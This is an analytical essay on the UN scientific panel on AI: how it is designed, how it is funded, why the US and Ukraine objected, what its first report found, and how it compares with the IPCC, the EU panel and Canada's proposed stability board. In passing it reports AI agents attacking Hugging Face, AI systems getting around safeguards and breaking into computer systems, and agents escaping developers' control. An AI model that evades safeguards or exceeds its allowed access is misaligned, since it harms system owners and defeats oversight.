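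The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments or employers. Guterres had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Americans can therefore hold at most 5% of the seats, although the US has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

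Candidates for the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't specify which interests disqualify a candidate or require the UN to publish the disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires members of its own scientific panel to be independent of every AI developer. The UN's looser rule allows in people who know how companies work, such as Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. That is a reasonable choice, but it would be easier to defend if the UN published the disclosures.

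The panel must publish a yearly report that summarises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. It may not deal with military uses of AI. This restriction is awkward when a model can find weaknesses in software, because the panel can assess the danger of criminals using the model but not its use by armies.

The resolution provides no new money for the panel. The UN supports it from existing resources and voluntary contributions, and must make the contributions public. The preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and one foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) points out that a body meant to serve poorer countries depends on rich ones and a foundation. The resolution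 also invites contributions from the private sector, so an AI developer could lawfully fund the panel, though none is on the list so far.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI and the panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. The chairs of the second meeting must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments don't have to respond to the panel's findings. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue during a review in its 2027–28 session, before the panel members' terms end in February 2029.

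### The American objection and the Ukrainian one

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Six months later, the US demanded a vote on the appointment of the 40 members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Most US allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

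The US delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to Associated Press, she also said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The panel can't set rules, inspect companies or tell governments what to do, so the objection that countries cede authority to it is wrong. The worry about what the panel could lead to is more reasonable. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November he went further and asked them to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. A government that opposes all international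 regulation of AI can fairly see the panel as a step towards it. However, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the US could accept the science now and still refuse a treaty later.

The US also complained that the selection was not transparent, and it has a point. The Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, so a government that objected to one person had to vote against the whole list, abstain or keep quiet. Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. One member out of 40 can't control a report, but the resolution doesn't define a disqualifying conflict, so there was no rule for settling Ukraine's complaint.

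Britain voted in favour but asked the panel's members to agree and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This would take almost no effort and would make the panel's work easier to trust, whoever was on it.

### What the first report found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) describes the preliminary report as a foundation for the first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

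The panel sees timing as the central problem. Governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may miss their chance to prevent harm. The panel notes that the leading developers hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk. But the developers define those levels themselves, and nobody outside verifies them.

The panel also looked at whether governance works. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments, mostly at the level of individual companies. Few of them measure their real-world effects; some measure nothing, and others measure only inputs. The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about how effective these instruments are, and it may publish a separate brief on them.

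A three-month search could have missed good studies, but the gap is plausible. Even the careful study of the White House commitments had no scores from before the companies made them. The finding about developers' control of information is also believable, but it is weaker independent confirmation than it looks, because the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for it and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel.

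The panel comes close to giving advice once, when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuing dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. It may be right, but a UN body would be expected to favor a UN-based platform.

### Five designs

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to the UN panel. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers, but the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers had the final say over the text. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The report covers only general-purpose AI and focuses on risks.

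The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the model people most often propose for AI. Hundreds of scientists review the published research on climate change in long reports. Delegates from its 195 member governments then have to agree on every sentence of a short summary for policymakers.

The EU's scientific panel is closer to enforcement. It has up to 60 independent experts and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk in the EU. Suppose academics find that a model on sale in Europe will help almost anyone attack a power grid. The panel can set out the facts and its reasons in an alert, and the AI Office can then investigate. If the panel needs more information for its own work, it can ask the Commission to demand it.

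Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board is only an idea so far. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in September 2026 that the world needed a technology body like the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to agree on standards for banks and markets, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the idea with other G7 governments and said the new board would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

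| Body | Who appoints | Who approves the text | How often it reports | Can it obtain company data? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | Every year, plus briefs | Only if companies volunteer it | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; countries nominate advisers | The chair and writers | About every year, plus updates | Only if companies volunteer it | No |
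| IPCC | Scientists whom governments elect choose the authors, mostly from governments' nominations | Governments, for the summary | Every six or seven years, plus special reports | No; it reviews published research | No |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The panel | Whenever it sees a risk | Yes, if the Commission agrees to demand it | The AI Office receives alerts but need not act |
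| Technology Stability Board | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | It would need models to test | Undecided |

### Independence and the consent of governments

The UN panel decides what goes into its text, and governments can't edit it. Its members declare broad agreement without each having to endorse every point.

The IPCC's method gives governments much more control over the summary, and some simple arithmetic shows what this costs. Suppose each of 195 governments has a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

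0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 14%.

If 40 scientists had to agree unanimously, and each had the same 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the sentence would have a 67% chance of passing. In practice, delegates negotiate over the wording, so a sentence is more likely to become vaguer than to disappear. The scientists can also refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. But governments do sometimes delete material. In 2014 they removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from a summary, although the charts stayed in the longer documents.

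A government that has approved each sentence of a report finds it hard to dismiss the report later. The UN panel lacks this protection, and the US rejected the panel before it had written anything.

For AI, the UN's choice still seems better. The most important sentences would be about a few companies in two countries, and under the IPCC's rules either country could block them. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the US rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so his delegates would probably not have approved a summary that called for outside checks on American developers. A compromise would be to let governments comment on drafts and to publish their comments with the panel's replies, as the IPCC already does for its longer reports. Readers could then see what each government had wanted removed.

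### Breadth and speed

An AI panel can't copy the climate panel's timetable. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer between yearly reports. If the trend lasted for the six years or so between climate assessments, they would become more than a thousand times longer.

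Even a yearly report can be out of date within weeks. The preliminary report appeared in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel's general warning that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking held up well, but a minister who read the report in August would have found nothing in it about the attack.

A benchmark score is out of date within months, while the fact that a few companies hold most of the evidence will probably be true for years. It therefore makes sense to put lasting findings in the yearly report and news in briefs. The resolution lets the panel issue briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, and the International AI Safety Report has already published updates between editions. The briefs the panel has suggested so far, on subjects such as the environment and child safety, are useful but aren't a way to respond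 to an emergency.

The panel covers seven fields, from economics to human rights, and has members from every region. This breadth slows it down but also helps it find problems that a narrower group would probably miss. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. A study of whether frontier models might escape human control would not cover these errors, but an Ethiopian hospital needs to know about them before it lets a chatbot give patients instructions.

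Governments also want different things from the panel. China asked it to make capacity-building (help for countries that lack expertise) a core issue. If the panel tries to satisfy everyone in one yearly document, each subject will get only a few pages.

### Advice and power

On the day of Trump's speech, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries issued a statement urging UN members to explore an institution that could do more than advise. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), the institution could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The signatories include Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey.

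The Technology Stability Board is Canada's candidate for such a role, but the Financial Stability Board doesn't do the kind of evaluation Solomon describes. It has no bank inspectors and cannot give banks orders. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, who agree on a standard and then apply it at home with their own legal powers.

A technology board that really followed this model would agree on common tests, and each country's own institute would run them on its own developers' models. This could start fairly quickly, since Britain and the US already have institutes that test models. A board with its own laboratory would take much longer to set up and would need a way to make developers hand over unreleased models. Under either plan, no outsider can force the US government to take part. Without the US and China, the board's member countries would have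 accounted for just 13 of the 107 notable models of 2025, or 12%.

Members could get around this by making the board's evaluation a condition of selling a model in their countries, much as the EU applies its AI Act to foreign developers. This should work for a group of large, rich markets, because a developer would lose a lot by staying out. The condition would not cover a model that a developer tests internally in California and never sells abroad.

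Agreement doesn't guarantee action, even in the Financial Stability Board, which Canada wants to imitate. In 2020 the G20 adopted a plan to make payments between countries cheaper and faster. The board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) finds that meaningful progress still depends on national authorities carrying out the plan.

Canada has not got far with its proposal either. Carney raised AI with Chinese President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and the leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account of the meeting gives no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Solomon was still telling reporters on 3 December that something had to be set up very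 quickly.

### Duplication and missing data

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report review much of the same research and publish at about the same intervals, and Bengio is involved in both. The panel lists a series of AI summits, a network of national safety institutes and several standards bodies that also bring governments and experts together. Each extra body takes up the time of the same small group of specialists.

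There are reasons to keep both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The panel has a formal mandate from the General Assembly, and countries not invited to the Bletchley summit had a chance to nominate members. The safety report depends more on the continued interest of Britain and the summit hosts, but a dispute at the UN can't stop it. If the panel relied on the safety report for technical risks, it could spend its time on languages, jobs and poorer countries, which the safety report covers less well.

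Bengio's double role is harder to defend. If he is wrong about something, both documents may repeat the error, and readers could mistake the repetition for agreement between two independent groups. Canada is also investing $150 million in his work on building a safer kind of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Panel members have to disclose this sort of professional interest, though nothing suggests that the money influenced either document. The simplest remedy would be for somebody else to chair one of the groups.

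Lack of access to developers' data is a more serious weakness than duplication. OpenAI reported to California's investigators about three times as many cases of losing control of agents as it disclosed publicly. A panel using only public documents would have started from the lower count and could not have corrected it through scientific skill alone.

Not all independent research comes from companies, as the panel's defenders can point out. Academics test models that are already on the market, and the panel didn't need confidential information for its figures on languages and computing power. But this doesn't help with unreleased models or failed tests, which regulators most need to know about.

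National authorities are probably the best route to better access. The EU's AI Office can demand information about incidents, and California receives confidential incident reports from developers. These authorities could remove company names and trade secrets and send totals to the panel in a common format. Guterres has called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Some confidentiality rules might have to change first, but no treaty would be necessary. The panel could then publish the first count of AI incidents that didn't depend on what companies chose to announce.

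### Whether such bodies have changed anything

The clearest evidence that scientific bodies can affect policy comes from climate change. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Within days, British ministers cited it when they asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the country's target. The advisers recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament put that target into law in place of an 80% cut. Good science can help a willing government act, but it rarely persuades an unwilling one. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment.

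Scientific advice seems to have more effect when a decision has to follow it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years using reports from expert panels. The original treaty aimed only to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. By 1990, as evidence of the damage grew, governments had agreed to phase them out. Chemical companies' work on substitutes also contributed to that decision, but governments still had to return to the question on a fixed date with the evidence in front of them. The Global Dialogue brings governments together every year but doesn't require them to decide anything.

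In 2011, the Financial Stability Board named 29 banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. The board had no power over these banks itself, but its members did, and national regulators later made the banks hold extra capital. This is the best precedent for Canada's proposal, and it also shows how much such a body depends on having the right members. The board is now watching AI too, and in August its chair warned about the risks that frontier models pose to the financial system (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

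The International AI Safety Report has had some influence on the wording of laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report that cites it, and SB 53 drew on that expert report. The safety report's first edition also makes much the same point as the warning California's Assembly committee quoted about acting on thin evidence or waiting too long. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. It's hard to say how much any of this mattered, because developers had already published safety frameworks and politicians in both California and the EU already wanted a law.

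There is less to report about the UN panel. At the General Assembly's main meeting in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). ChatGPT and the summer's incidents explain this increase at least as well as the panel's July report does. In their statement, the 20 countries justified their request by citing AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

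The governments with the most influence over developers have shown little interest in the panel. In September, Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres, the panel's main champion, leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework Guterres wants.

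There is no public sign that any developer has changed a test, a safeguard or a release date because of the panel. That is unsurprising after only five months, since the panel has asked nothing of developers. Its work is more likely to have an effect first in countries without testers of their own. A health ministry might cite the findings on translation when deciding whether to buy a chatbot, in which case the panel would influence a deployer before any developer.
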